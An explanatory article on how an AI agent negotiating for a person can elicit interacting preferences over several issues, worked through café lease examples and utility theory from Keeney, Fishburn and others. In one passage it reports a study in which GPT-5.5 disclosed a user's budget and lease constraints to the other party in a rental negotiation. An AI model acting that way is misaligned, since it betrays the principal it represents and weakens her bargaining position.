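# Eliciting non-additive preferences over several issues for an AI agent that negotiates on a person's behalf

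## What makes a person's preferences non-additive?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, and how much, in a form that someone else can act on. Negotiation requires it whenever one person, the *principal*, has an *agent* bargain for them. The agent may be a human, such as a lawyer or broker, or software, called an AI agent. Such software is already on sale. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several products that talk to other people on a principal's behalf, including Pine AI, which disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by telephone.

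Most negotiations cover several *issues*, which decision analysts call attributes. In a commercial lease, these include rent, floor area, opening hours and repairs. An *offer* proposes a level for every issue. To compare offers, the agent usually gives each one a score. The simplest score is a weighted sum, in which the agent rates the offer on each issue separately, multiplies each rating by a weight for the issue's importance, and adds up the results.

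A score is *additive* if it is the sum of separate scores, one for each issue, and *non-additive* if the contribution of one issue depends on the level of another. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, observe that most models in research on automated negotiation use additive scores. They consider this often too simple for real negotiations, because real issues are interdependent. For example, a manufacturer wants certain parts in certain quantities at certain times, and a shipment of one part may be of little use without the others.

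### A café lease

Suppose a café owner sends an agent to negotiate a lease on new premises. The rent is already fixed and two issues remain open: the floor area, and the hours during which the landlord will let her open. Write *a* for the area and *h* for the hours, each on a scale from 0 (the worst level under discussion) to 1 (the best). Her utility for a lease is

u = 0.25a + 0.25h + 0.5ah.

The first two terms on their own would be an ordinary weighted sum. The third term multiplies the two issues together, so it is large only when both are good. It is there because space pays only while the café is open, and extra tables earn nothing behind a locked door. (The level h = 0 stands for the shortest hours under discussion. The café still opens for part of the day, which is why area keeps some worth even there.)

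| | Worst hours (h = 0) | Best hours (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest area (a = 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Largest area (a = 1) | 0.25 | 1 |
| What the extra area adds | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Going from the smallest area to the largest adds 0.25 + 0.5h, which is 0.25 at the worst hours and 0.75 at the best. So this owner has no single answer to the question "how much does floor area matter to you?" If she pictures short hours when asked, she will give area a third of the importance she would give it if she pictured long ones.

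No choice of weights can match her values for all four leases. In any additive score that gives the worst lease 0, the scores of the two mixed leases (large area with bad hours, small area with good hours) must add up to the score of the best lease. Her values for the mixed leases add up to 0.5, but her value for the best lease is 1. Equal weights of 0.5 give the best and worst leases the right scores, but they give each mixed lease 0.5, twice what it is worth to her.

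### Value and utility

The numbers in the table rank gambles over leases as well as the leases themselves. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains that a *value function*, a score that correctly ranks outcomes that are certain, is sufficient as long as every choice leads to one known result. Under uncertainty, the agent needs a *utility function*, a score whose expected value also ranks gambles over outcomes correctly.

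A gamble shows the difference between a value function and a utility function. Suppose the landlord offers the largest area with the worst hours, which is worth 0.25 to the owner. Her agent can accept or wait for a final proposal, which we assume for simplicity she must take. That proposal has a 40 per cent chance of being the best lease and a 60 per cent chance of being the worst, so the expected utility of waiting is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. This is more than 0.25, so she would want the agent to wait. Taking the square root of every score would leave the order of the leases unchanged. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) points out that any increasing transformation of a value function preserves the ranking. But the current offer would then score 0.5 while waiting would still score 0.4, and an agent that maximised the expected score would accept. Both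 sets of scores are value functions for this owner because they rank the leases correctly, but only the original is her utility function, because its expected values also match her preference for the gamble.

To find an outcome's utility, Abbas describes asking for the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. The utility is *p*. The 0.25 in the table means that the owner would be just as content with a large shop on short hours as with a one-in-four chance of the best lease and a three-in-four chance of the worst. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, warns that answering such questions takes a skill with probability that many people lack, and that many find them confusing and irrelevant.

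An agent can hardly avoid gambles, though, because whenever it refuses an offer, the talks may produce something better or may collapse. The utility of ending the talks without a deal is the principal's *reservation value*, and an agent should accept nothing below it. Suppose that without a deal the owner stays in her present premises, which are worth 0.3 to her. The large shop with the worst hours is worth only 0.25, so she would be better off walking away, but an agent using equal weights would score it at 0.5 and accept it.

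The owner's preferences are non-additive as a utility function, but an additive value function for them does exist. The café formula can be rewritten as u = 0.5(a + 0.5)(h + 0.5) − 0.125. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the additive score log(a + 0.5) + log(h + 0.5) correctly ranks all leases whose terms are certain. Smith and Dyer do the same with a formula that multiplies the quality of a person's life, its length and a function of yearly consumption.

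However, the usual way of asking does not lead to that function. Smith and Dyer show how an analyst who asks about each issue in isolation can add scores that should be multiplied, and so rank the alternatives wrongly. Adding also gives the wrong ranking in the café example. A balanced lease with a = 0.5 and h = 0.5 is worth 0.375 to the owner, and a lopsided one with a = 1 and h = 0.1 is worth 0.325. The equal-weight sum gives the balanced lease 0.5 and the lopsided one 0.55, so it picks the wrong lease even though no gamble is involved.

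### Complements and substitutes

Area and hours are *complements* for the café owner. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines two things as complements if getting one is worth more to a person who has the other than to a person who does not. For the café owner, these values are 0.75 and 0.25, and their difference, 0.5, is the coefficient of *ah* in the formula. The textbook's example is a traveller who needs a flight and a hotel room for the same day. Abbas uses the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, in which the preferred thickness of the peanut butter depends on how much jelly there is.

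Two items are *substitutes* when the pair is worth less than the sum of their separate values, so each is worth less to a person who already has the other. Robu and Klein describe a buyer whose utility includes the terms 7x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if the buyer gets the item and 0 if not. Under these terms, the first item alone is worth 7, the second alone is worth 5, and the pair is worth 7, so the second item adds nothing for a buyer who has the first.

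Whether two things are complements or substitutes depends on the person and the circumstances as much as on the things. Two outings on one day are substitutes, in the textbook's example, for a holidaymaker who would enjoy one and be worn out by two. If both lie close together at the end of a long journey they may be complements, because only the pair justifies the travelling. Floor area and opening hours can change places too. Imagine a second café owner who mainly needs enough turnover to cover a loan. More tables would get her most of the way there, and so would longer hours, and having both helps only a little more. Her utility might be

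u = 0.75a + 0.75h − 0.5ah,

which makes each mixed lease worth 0.75 and the best lease 1. Extra area now adds 0.75 at the worst hours and only 0.25 at the best.

A weighted sum can miss the difference between the two owners. Both might truthfully say that area and hours matter equally to them, so both agents would use weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and negotiate identically. But if both owners have a reservation value of 0.3, the first wants her agent to refuse a large shop with the worst hours, while the second would be delighted with it.

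One remedy is to combine the two issues into one. Morton suggests this for coffee and milk, because he does not drink his coffee black and so cannot rate "coffee" without knowing whether milk comes with it. The café owner could likewise rate combinations of area and hours. This works for two issues with a few levels each, but two issues with ten levels each make a hundred combinations. The other remedy is to keep the issues separate and add terms for their interactions, as the café formula does. Robu and Klein give the general version for yes-or-no issues, with a weight for each issue, each interacting pair, each interacting group of three, and so on. The café's 0.5ah has the same form as their pair terms. A negotiation over 100 issues has 4,950 possible pairs, so in practice somebody has to work out which interactions are worth asking about.

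### Reversals

In both café formulas more area is always better, and the hours affect only how much better. Sometimes the direction of preference itself changes. Suppose now that area, rent and everything else are fixed, and the landlord may or may not include a terrace and may or may not permit evening opening. The first owner's utilities are these:

| | No evening opening | Evening opening |
|---|---|---|
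| No terrace | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Terrace | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| What the terrace adds | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Her customers would sit outside after work. If the café can stay open for them, a terrace raises the lease's value to her from 0.6 to 1.0. If it has to close in the afternoon, she would have to furnish and clean a terrace that stays empty, which lowers the lease's value from 0.4 to 0.2. This is a *reversal*, meaning that whether she wants one thing at all depends on what she gets elsewhere. Only the terrace reverses here, since evening opening adds value either way, 0.2 without a terrace and 0.8 with one.

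The terrace and the evening hours are also complements by the textbook's definition, since +0.4 is more than −0.2. This kind of reversal occurs when complementarity is strong enough to push one of the gains below zero. The textbook's travel example allows for it, since a flight without a hotel room may be worth little or may leave the traveller worse off than no booking at all. Morton describes a house buyer who enjoys extra space if the price is low, because there is money left for parties. If the price is high, the buyer can't afford parties and the extra space only adds cleaning.

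A weighted sum misrepresents reversals more seriously than it did the café's first pair of issues. An agent with the wrong weight for floor area still correctly pushes for more of it, but no weight works for the terrace. A positive weight makes the agent ask for a terrace even if the lease closes the café at five, and a negative one makes it concede the terrace even when evening hours are already agreed. Taking a logarithm doesn't help either, because in any additive score the terrace adds the same amount, positive or negative, whatever the hours.

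A formula can also imply that a preference reverses outside the range it was written for. In the café formula, extra area adds 0.25 + 0.5*h*, which is positive for every *h* between 0 and 1 but would turn negative if *h* could fall below −0.5. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves, for three standard forms of utility function, that if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, then either preferences over some issues reverse or the function must be additive. Lease terms do have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly, but it is still a reason to be careful when a landlord proposes hours much shorter than any the owner had in mind when she answered the questions.

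### Why delegation raises the stakes

An owner who negotiates for herself may never have put into words how these issues interact, and may not need to. When the landlord says she can have the terrace but must close at five, she pictures the empty tables and objects. She notices the interaction because she is considering a specific offer. An agent negotiating for her has only what she told it and what it can infer. If its instructions simply list the terrace as desirable, it has good reason to accept.

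Inference fills some of the gap. A lawyer who has handled many café leases, or a language model trained on a lot of text about cafés, might well infer that a terrace is probably of little use to a café that closes at five. But general knowledge isn't enough to determine whether this owner would find the terrace mildly useful, useless or a burden, and the decision to accept depends on which it is.

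In an experiment called *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic set up a marketplace for employees in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers, partly to learn whether the agents could work out what people wanted. According to NDTV, 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's language model, Claude, first briefly interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, what they wanted to buy, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic then turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. A participant could have mentioned that she wanted a tent only if she also got a sleeping bag, but none of the interview topics would have prompted her to.

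How much this matters depends on whether the principal can step in later. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes earlier studies of AI agents dealing with one another in which the user speaks to the agent only before the task begins, if at all. A user who forgets to mention an interaction then cannot add it later. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* assumes that the principal and agent can exchange clarifications and results while the agent talks to the other side. That gives the owner a second chance to notice the problem with the terrace, provided the agent asks her before it accepts.

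When an agent has authority to close the deal, its mistakes become contract terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining between firms and their suppliers, notes that firms can use agents for the many small contracts they had no time to negotiate individually, which spreads both the gains and any systematic errors across all of them. If a café chain gave its agent the wrong weights, it would get the same kind of bad lease in every town where the agent negotiated.

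Telling the agent more can help, but the agent may reveal what it learns. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints to the other party during a rental negotiation. A landlord who learns that the terrace is worthless to the café owner without evening opening could charge her more for the evenings. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues also note, in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, that users are often unwilling or unable to engage with a negotiation system at length. They recommend that agents ask some of their questions during the talks, when it is clearer which answers would change a decision. For example, the agent might send the café owner a single message on the day the landlord makes his proposal, asking whether she would still want the terrace if she had to close at five.

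## When is a weighted sum enough?

A weighted sum is enough when the principal's preferences satisfy an independence condition, but which condition depends on how the agent uses the score. Ranking offers whose terms are certain requires a weaker condition than deciding whether to gamble on a better offer. Each issue's rating can take any form, such as rising steeply and then levelling off, as long as it depends on that issue alone. People often assume independence without checking it. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, a 1965 article by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, observes that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly.

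### Preferential independence

A group of issues is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the principal's ranking of outcomes that involve no uncertainty and differ only on that group is the same however the other issues are fixed. Let x and y be two settings of the group and z a setting of the other issues. If she likes (y, z) at least as much as (x, z) for one z, she must do so for every z.

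To test this, the agent asks the person to compare two offers, changes something the offers have in common, and asks again. Suppose the café owner's rent is open after all. She would pay up to £200 a month more for the largest area than for the smallest at the worst hours, and up to £600 more at the best hours. When her agent asks whether she would take the extra area for £400 a month, she says no at the worst hours and yes at the best, so area and rent, taken as a pair, are not preferentially independent of hours. Her preference on each single issue stays the same, because she always wants more area and lower rent.

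Issues are *mutually* preferentially independent if every group of them passes this test. Smith and Dyer state the classic result that, with three or more issues, an additive value function exists if and only if the issues are mutually preferentially independent. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, roughly that a loss on one issue can exactly offset a gain on another. So the café owner had an additive value function while the rent was fixed, but she has none once it is negotiable.

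With only two issues, mutual preferential independence is too weak. It requires only that the order of levels on each issue stays the same whatever happens on the other. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an artificial example in which the first issue has levels 1, 2 and 3, the second has levels 1, 3 and 5, and the person ranks outcomes by the number x₁x₂ + x₁^x₂:

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 5 |
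|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x₁ = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x₁ = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so both issues pass. But no additive score f(x₁) + g(x₂) gives the same ranking. If one did, the two 4s would require f(2) + g(1) = f(1) + g(3), and the two 6s would require f(1) + g(5) = f(3) + g(1). Adding these equations and cancelling the common terms gives f(2) + g(5) = f(3) + g(3). The person would then have to be indifferent between two outcomes that the table scores differently, at 42 and 36.

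Two issues therefore need an extra condition, which Smith and Dyer call corresponding trade-offs. Morton explains a version of it, the Reidemeister condition, with four pairs of houses, each made up of a larger, more expensive house and a smaller, cheaper one. The same steps in size and price recur from pair to pair. A buyer who is indifferent within three of the pairs must be indifferent within the fourth. Any additive score has this property, by the same adding and cancelling as above. For the converse, which is harder to prove, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960) builds on a geometrical theorem about three families of parallel lines in a plane. In effect, if the condition holds, one can stretch the scales of the two issues until all the indifference curves are straight and parallel.

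Leases often have only a few levels for each issue, so the set of possible outcomes is finite. Fishburn notes that no fixed number of cancellation conditions is sufficient for additivity on every finite set. He suggests looking deliberately for violations, or writing the person's stated preferences as inequalities between sums and checking whether any set of scores satisfies them all. Software can easily do the second check. If a solution exists, what she has said so far is consistent with additive preferences, but this does not prove that her preferences are additive.

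### Utility independence

An issue or group of issues is *utility independent* of the others if the principal's ranking of gambles over it does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney (1971) introduced the idea in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*.

Panchal's lecture slides, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, illustrate the test for utility independence with an example about fire engines. The second ladder truck will reach a fire in 6 minutes, and the first is equally likely to take 1 minute or 5. The analyst asks what certain time for the first truck would be just as good as that gamble, then changes the second truck's time to 8 minutes and asks again. If the answer changes, the first truck's time is not utility independent of the second's.

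The café owner's agent can do the same with a 50-50 gamble between the smallest and the largest area. At the worst hours the gamble is worth 0.125 to her, which is also what an area of a = 0.5 is worth. At the best hours both are worth 0.625. She gives the same answer each time, so area is utility independent of hours. Her formula shows why, since it can be rearranged as

u = 0.25h + (0.25 + 0.5h)a.

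Under utility independence, changing the hours can only multiply her utility for area by a positive factor and add a constant. Hours can therefore affect how much area matters to her, but not how she ranks gambles over area.

Utility independence can hold in one direction but not the other, so the agent has to test each direction separately. In the terrace example, evening opening is utility independent of the terrace, because the owner prefers a higher chance of evening opening with or without a terrace. The terrace is not utility independent of evening opening, because she wants a higher chance of a terrace if the café can open in the evening and a lower chance if it can't. Utility independence implies preferential independence, since a sure outcome is a gamble with one possible result, but preferential independence doesn't imply utility independence.

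### Additive independence

Issues are *additive independent* if the principal's ranking of gambles depends only on each issue's own probabilities, and not on how the levels are combined. For two issues, the agent can ask her to compare these gambles:

- a 50-50 chance of the best lease (largest area, best hours) or the worst lease (smallest area, worst hours);
- a 50-50 chance of the largest area with the worst hours or the smallest area with the best hours.

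Both gambles give her a half chance of the largest area and a half chance of the best hours. They differ only in whether the good levels occur together, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between them. The condition fails for both café owners. The first values the gambles at 0.5 and 0.25, while the second values them at 0.5 and 0.75 and so prefers the mixed leases.

Fishburn proves that utility is additive if and only if the person is indifferent between every two such 50-50 gambles that give each issue the same probabilities. For two issues the proof takes a few lines. Compare a lease (a, h) with the worst lease, (0, 0). Indifference means that

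½u(a, h) + ½u(0, 0) = ½u(a, 0) + ½u(0, h).

Setting u(0, 0) = 0 gives u(a, h) = u(a, 0) + u(0, h), a sum of one score for area and one for hours. Utility need not be smooth or continuous for this argument, but every combination of levels must be possible. If the landlord refuses some combinations, a condition on 50-50 gambles is not generally enough, and it must also cover gambles with other probabilities.

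Additive independence is a demanding condition. Fishburn illustrates it with an income of either $5,000 or $100,000 in each of two years. One gamble gives an even chance of two poor years or two rich ones, and the other guarantees one of each, with either order equally likely. Additive independence requires indifference between the two gambles, but Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second. He thought indifference more plausible when the issues are different in kind. Even then the condition can fail, as in the café example, where floor area and opening hours are very different issues but the owner needs both.

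### The multiplicative form

When additive independence fails but utility independence holds, the possible forms are still very limited. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states that if two issues are each utility independent of the other, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form, for any number of issues, is

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

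Here uᵢ is the utility of issue i alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *scaling constant* kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with issue i at its best level and all the others at their worst, which an analyst obtains by asking further questions. The *interaction constant* K then follows from the others. At the best outcome, u and every uᵢ equal 1, so K must satisfy 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁) … (1 + Kkₙ). The first café owner has k = 0.25 for both issues, which gives K = 8, since 1 + 8 = 3 × 3. Her formula becomes

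1 + 8u = (1 + 2a)(1 + 2h).

The reason for this form is easiest to see with two issues. Because area is utility independent of hours, changing the hours can only shift and stretch the utility of area. With u(0, 0) = 0, that means u(a, h) = u(0, h) + m(h)u(a, 0), where m(h) is the stretching factor. Because hours are utility independent of area, it is also true that u(a, h) = u(a, 0) + n(a)u(0, h). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

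[m(h) − 1] / u(0, h) = [n(a) − 1] / u(a, 0).

The left side depends only on hours and the right side only on area. They can be equal for every lease only if both are the same constant, and that constant is K. So m(h) = 1 + Ku(0, h), and substituting this into the first expression gives

u(a, h) = u(a, 0) + u(0, h) + Ku(a, 0)u(0, h).

Multiplying by K and adding 1 turns the right side into a product of two factors, as in the general formula. If K = 0, the last term disappears and utility is additive.

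The sign of K shows whether the issues are complements or substitutes. If the scaling constants add up to less than 1, K is positive and the issues are complements, worth more together than separately. If the constants add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and the issues are substitutes. They are substitutes for the second café owner, who has k = 0.75 for both issues and K = −8/9. The 50-50 test for additive independence also shows the sign of K, because a person with positive K prefers the gamble between the best and worst leases, and a person with negative K prefers the one between the mixed leases.

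For three or more issues, Keeney's theorem requires one issue to be utility independent of all the others, and each pair of that issue and one other to be preferentially independent of the rest. That is one condition per issue. *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, where Keeney proved the theorem in 1974, argues that people can reasonably be expected to judge these conditions, because each involves only a trade-off between two issues or a gamble over one. He had tried the two-issue version with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. She had no formal scientific training, but he verified utility independence with her and built a function that seemed to fit her preferences reasonably well.

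The multiplicative form uses a single constant, K, for every interaction. With three issues, the coefficient for each pair is K times the product of the two scaling constants, and the coefficient for all three together is K² times the product of all three. Every pair must therefore interact in the same direction. The form cannot represent a tenant for whom area and hours are complements while a terrace and a large window are substitutes. It also cannot represent the café owner's preferences once rent is included, because her trade-off between area and rent depends on the hours.

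Keeney nevertheless considered the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for about four or more issues, and suggested that they may be good approximations even when the conditions do not hold exactly. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* notes that the standard theorem assumes every combination of levels is possible, and proves that the theorem needs two additional conditions when some combinations are impossible. This can happen in a negotiation, for example when a landlord never allows a terrace together with evening opening.

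### What logarithms can and cannot do

Taking logarithms of the multiplicative form gives

ln(1 + Ku) = ln(1 + Kk₁u₁) + … + ln(1 + Kkₙuₙ).

If K is positive, the left side rises whenever u rises, so the sum on the right is an additive value function. (If K is negative, the left side falls as u rises, and changing the sign of every term corrects the ranking.) The first café owner's logarithmic score comes from this sum. Written as ln(1 + 2a) + ln(1 + 2h), it differs from the earlier version only by a constant. The score is 1.281 for the lopsided lease (1, 0.1) and 1.386 for the balanced lease (0.5, 0.5).

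A person with multiplicative utility doesn't need a multiplicative model to rank offers whose outcomes are certain. A suitable additive model ranks them the same way, and the agent can also compare them with her reservation value if it converts that value to the same scale. Her present premises have a utility of 0.3, which becomes ln(1 + 8 × 0.3) = 1.224. The large shop with the worst hours scores ln 3 = 1.099, so the agent correctly turns it down if she can stay where she is.

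The two models can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Logarithms fail as the square roots did when the agent had to choose between accepting that shop and waiting for a 40 per cent chance of the best lease. The best lease scores 2.197 and the worst 0, so waiting has an expected score of 0.879. The offer scores 1.099, so the agent would accept it even though she wants the agent to wait.

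For the terrace, neither the logarithm nor any other increasing transformation can make the owner's utilities additive. Suppose her utility were u = F(t + e), where F is increasing, t depends only on the terrace and e depends only on evening opening. She prefers no terrace when there is no evening opening, so t must be higher without a terrace than with one. But she prefers a terrace when there is evening opening, which requires the opposite.

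A product can reproduce the terrace table if one of its factors can be negative. Let T and E be 1 if the lease includes a terrace or evening opening, respectively, and 0 if it doesn't. Then 1 − 15(u − 0.4) = (1 + 3T)(1 − 3E) gives all four utilities. The second factor changes from 1 to −2 when the café opens in the evening, and this change of sign reverses the owner's preference about the terrace. Because a negative number has no real logarithm, taking logarithms can't turn this product into a sum.

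### Three meanings of "interdependence"

Negotiators may call issues interdependent for quite different reasons, and an agent needs to know which it is dealing with.

The reason may be an *attitude to risk across issues*. Someone who prefers one rich year and one poor year to a gamble between two rich years and two poor ones may still have an additive value function for incomes that are certain. She dislikes the chance that everything goes badly at once. Her agent needs K, or something like it, only when it chooses between gambles. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) derives the most general utility functions that combine such an additive ranking with any attitude to risk. The multiplicative function is the special case in which utility is an exponential function of the additive score.

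*Diminishing returns within an issue* can look much the same from outside. Suppose a third café owner's utility is the logarithmic score itself, divided by 2.197 so that the best lease is worth 1. For her, the first half of the extra area adds more than the second half, but neither amount depends on the hours, so her utility is additive. Yet she ranks every certain lease exactly as the first owner does, including the balanced one above the lopsided one. An agent therefore couldn't work out which of the two owners it represents from choices between certain leases, however many it saw. It could with the 50-50 test, because the third owner is indifferent between the two gambles and the first is not.

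In a *reversal*, a person's preference on one or more issues flips depending on how the others are settled, so no sum of separate scores for each issue can even rank all the offers correctly. Fishburn gives the example of someone choosing dinner for two nights who wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak. Preferences between packages can reverse even when those on single issues don't, as with the café owner's preference about "more area for £400 a month". In either case, the agent needs a model with a joint term for the issues that interact.

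### Does strength of preference mean anything?

Another way to tell the first owner from the third is to ask whether the extra area improves the lease more at the best hours than at the worst, and if so, by how much. The first owner might say it improves the lease three times as much, and the third might say there is no difference. The question involves no gambles, but decision theorists disagree about whether it has a clear meaning.

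A value function is *measurable* if its levels rank outcomes and its differences rank improvements. Smith and Dyer borrow an example of a doctor who rates cities as places to live, giving San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If her scale is measurable, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. An increasing transformation of the scale keeps the order of the cities but can change which improvement is bigger.

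The main objection to strength of preference is that choices don't reveal it. If somebody picks San Francisco over Boston, an observer learns which she prefers but not by how much. Smith and Dyer report that the economist Mark Machina said that, if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. Morton accepts that strength of preference is unobservable but finds the idea natural, since a thirsty person on a hot day may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to nothing. Dyer and Sarin (1979) put the idea into practice by asking people to rank the differences between pairs of alternatives. The mathematics is also sound, since Caldini (2022), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, gives axioms under which a person can both rank alternatives and compare the differences between them. But the axioms can't show that a person's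 answers about those differences mean anything, which is what Machina doubted.

The dispute matters because the usual way of building a weighted sum relies, often implicitly, on strength of preference. An analyst asks what floor area would give half the improvement from the smallest to the largest, and scores that area at 0.5. If the first owner judges improvements by the differences in her formula, she will answer a = 0.5. But the additive score that ranks her leases correctly is ln(1 + 2a) + ln(1 + 2h), in which a = 0.366 earns half the points available for area. The proper midpoint is the area at which she would give up the same amount of another issue to move from the smallest area to the midpoint as to move from the midpoint to the largest. For her, that amount is a cut in hours from 1 to 0.366. Smith and Dyer find a similar gap in their quality-of-life example, where the natural answer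 is 0.60 and the correct one is 0.447. They doubt that many people could answer the proper question, since it requires them to find two unknown quantities at once.

The simple question is legitimate if preferences meet further conditions, which Smith and Dyer take from *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, another paper by Dyer and Sarin. Besides mutual preferential independence, preferences must satisfy *difference consistency*: if a person prefers x to y, then moving to x from an option worse than both must be a bigger improvement than moving to y from that same option. They must also satisfy *difference independence*, which means that the size of an improvement on one issue doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The first café owner's preferences violate difference independence if extra area is a bigger improvement for her when the hours are long.

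Smith and Dyer present their article as an argument between themselves, in which Smith proposes using money to avoid asking how strongly a person feels. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 more to her than Ann Arbor. Dyer replies that adding up such prices assumes that the price of each issue depends neither on the other issues nor on her starting salary, which are the same independence conditions expressed in dollars. Smith concedes this. His version still has the advantage that an agent can test the conditions with choices. The prices of £200 and £600 for the same floor area show that the conditions fail for the café owner.

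Even a sound measurable value function does not capture a principal's attitude to risk. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* treats measuring preferences with gambles as fundamentally different from measuring them with strength-of-preference judgments, and reports that the resulting functions differ in people's actual behaviour. A principal may feel that extra area is the same improvement whatever the hours and still dread a lease that is bad on both. Her agent should ask her about a gamble before it turns down a sure offer in the hope of a better one.

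## How does the Keeney–Raiffa interview work?

Even when an owner's preferences fit the multiplicative form, her agent still needs the numbers in the formula. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard way to find them in their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In an interview, an analyst asks the owner to compare outcomes, some certain and some not, and works out the numbers from her answers. Panchal summarises the procedure in five steps: the analyst explains the terms, finds out which independence conditions hold, elicits a utility function for each issue, elicits the scaling constants, then checks the answers against one another and repeats where they disagree.

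Allowing for interactions makes the interview hardly any longer. Keeney and Sicherman (1975) point out in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* that the additive and multiplicative forms need the same information: one utility function and one scaling constant for each issue. The answers then show which form applies.

### Issues, ranges and independence

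The analyst and the principal first agree on the issues to be negotiated and the worst and best level of each. The café owner's agent might ask, "What are the smallest and the largest premises the landlord could realistically offer you?" Suppose she says 60 and 140 square metres, and gives a range of 45 to 85 for weekly opening hours. Then a = 0.5 means 100 square metres and h = 0.5 means 65 hours. The landlord may make an offer that the formula does not cover if the ranges are too narrow, while ranges that are too wide force her to judge leases that nobody would sign.

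The agent then runs the independence tests. To test utility independence, it could ask: "Suppose you can open for 45 hours a week, and a coin toss decides whether you get 60 or 140 square metres. What guaranteed floor area would be just as good as the coin toss? Would your answer change if you could open for 85 hours?" The owner says 100 square metres both times, and the agent repeats the test with area and hours swapped. With three or more issues, the agent also needs to ask trade-off questions, like the earlier one about paying £400 a month for the extra area.

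### A utility function for each issue

The floor area in the owner's answer is a *certainty equivalent*, the sure level that a person finds just as good as a gamble. A few of these are enough to draw her utility function for an issue. The analyst gives the worst level a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, so the certainty equivalent of a 50-50 gamble between them has a utility of 0.5. The analyst then asks about 50-50 gambles between that level and each extreme to find the levels with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and can continue in the same way.

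Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, reports such a series of answers from Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of Woodward-Clyde's engineering consultancies. The issue was the share of fees that Woodward-Clyde kept as retained earnings, from 0 to 8 per cent.

| 50-50 gamble between | Equally good for certain | Utility of the sure level |
|---|---|---|
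| 0% and 8% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0% and 2% | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| 2% and 8% | 4% | 0.75 |
| 4% and 8% | 5.5% | 0.875 |

Every sure level is below the average of its gamble, so Nair was averse to risk on this issue. As a check, Keeney asked Nair to compare 4 per cent for certain with a three-in-four chance of 8 per cent and a one-in-four chance of nothing. Nair was indifferent, which agrees with the 0.75 in the table.

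An analyst can ask fewer questions by assuming the general shape of the curve. In Panchal's fire-engine example, the official is indifferent between a ladder truck that is certain to arrive in 4.5 minutes and one that is equally likely to take 1 minute or 7. If the analyst assumes the curve is exponential, that one answer determines it. The café owner's certainty equivalent is always the midpoint of the gamble, so her utility for each issue alone is a straight line.

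### Scaling constants

The single-issue functions all run from 0 to 1, and the scaling constants put them on a common scale. The direct way to obtain a constant is to ask about a gamble over every issue at once. The café owner's agent could ask: "You can take a lease with 140 square metres and 45 hours a week, or enter a draw. If you win, you get 140 square metres and 85 hours, and if you lose, you get 60 square metres and 45 hours. What chance of winning would make the draw just as good as the lease?" She says 0.25, so the constant for area, k₁, is 0.25. She gives the same answer for a lease with 60 square metres and 85 hours, so the constant for hours, k₂, is also 0.25.

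People seldom produce such a number at once. Keeney reached Nair's by trial and error, adjusting the probability until he was indifferent.

It is easier to answer a question about a trade-off with no gamble, but the answer gives only the ratio between two constants. Keeney asked Nair what level of retained earnings, combined with the worst retirement plan, would be as good as no retained earnings combined with the best retirement plan. Nair said 3 per cent, which has a utility of 0.66 on his curve for retained earnings. The constant for the retirement plan is therefore 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings. According to Keeney and Sicherman, analysts commonly ask the probability question only for the issue with the largest constant and use trade-offs for the rest.

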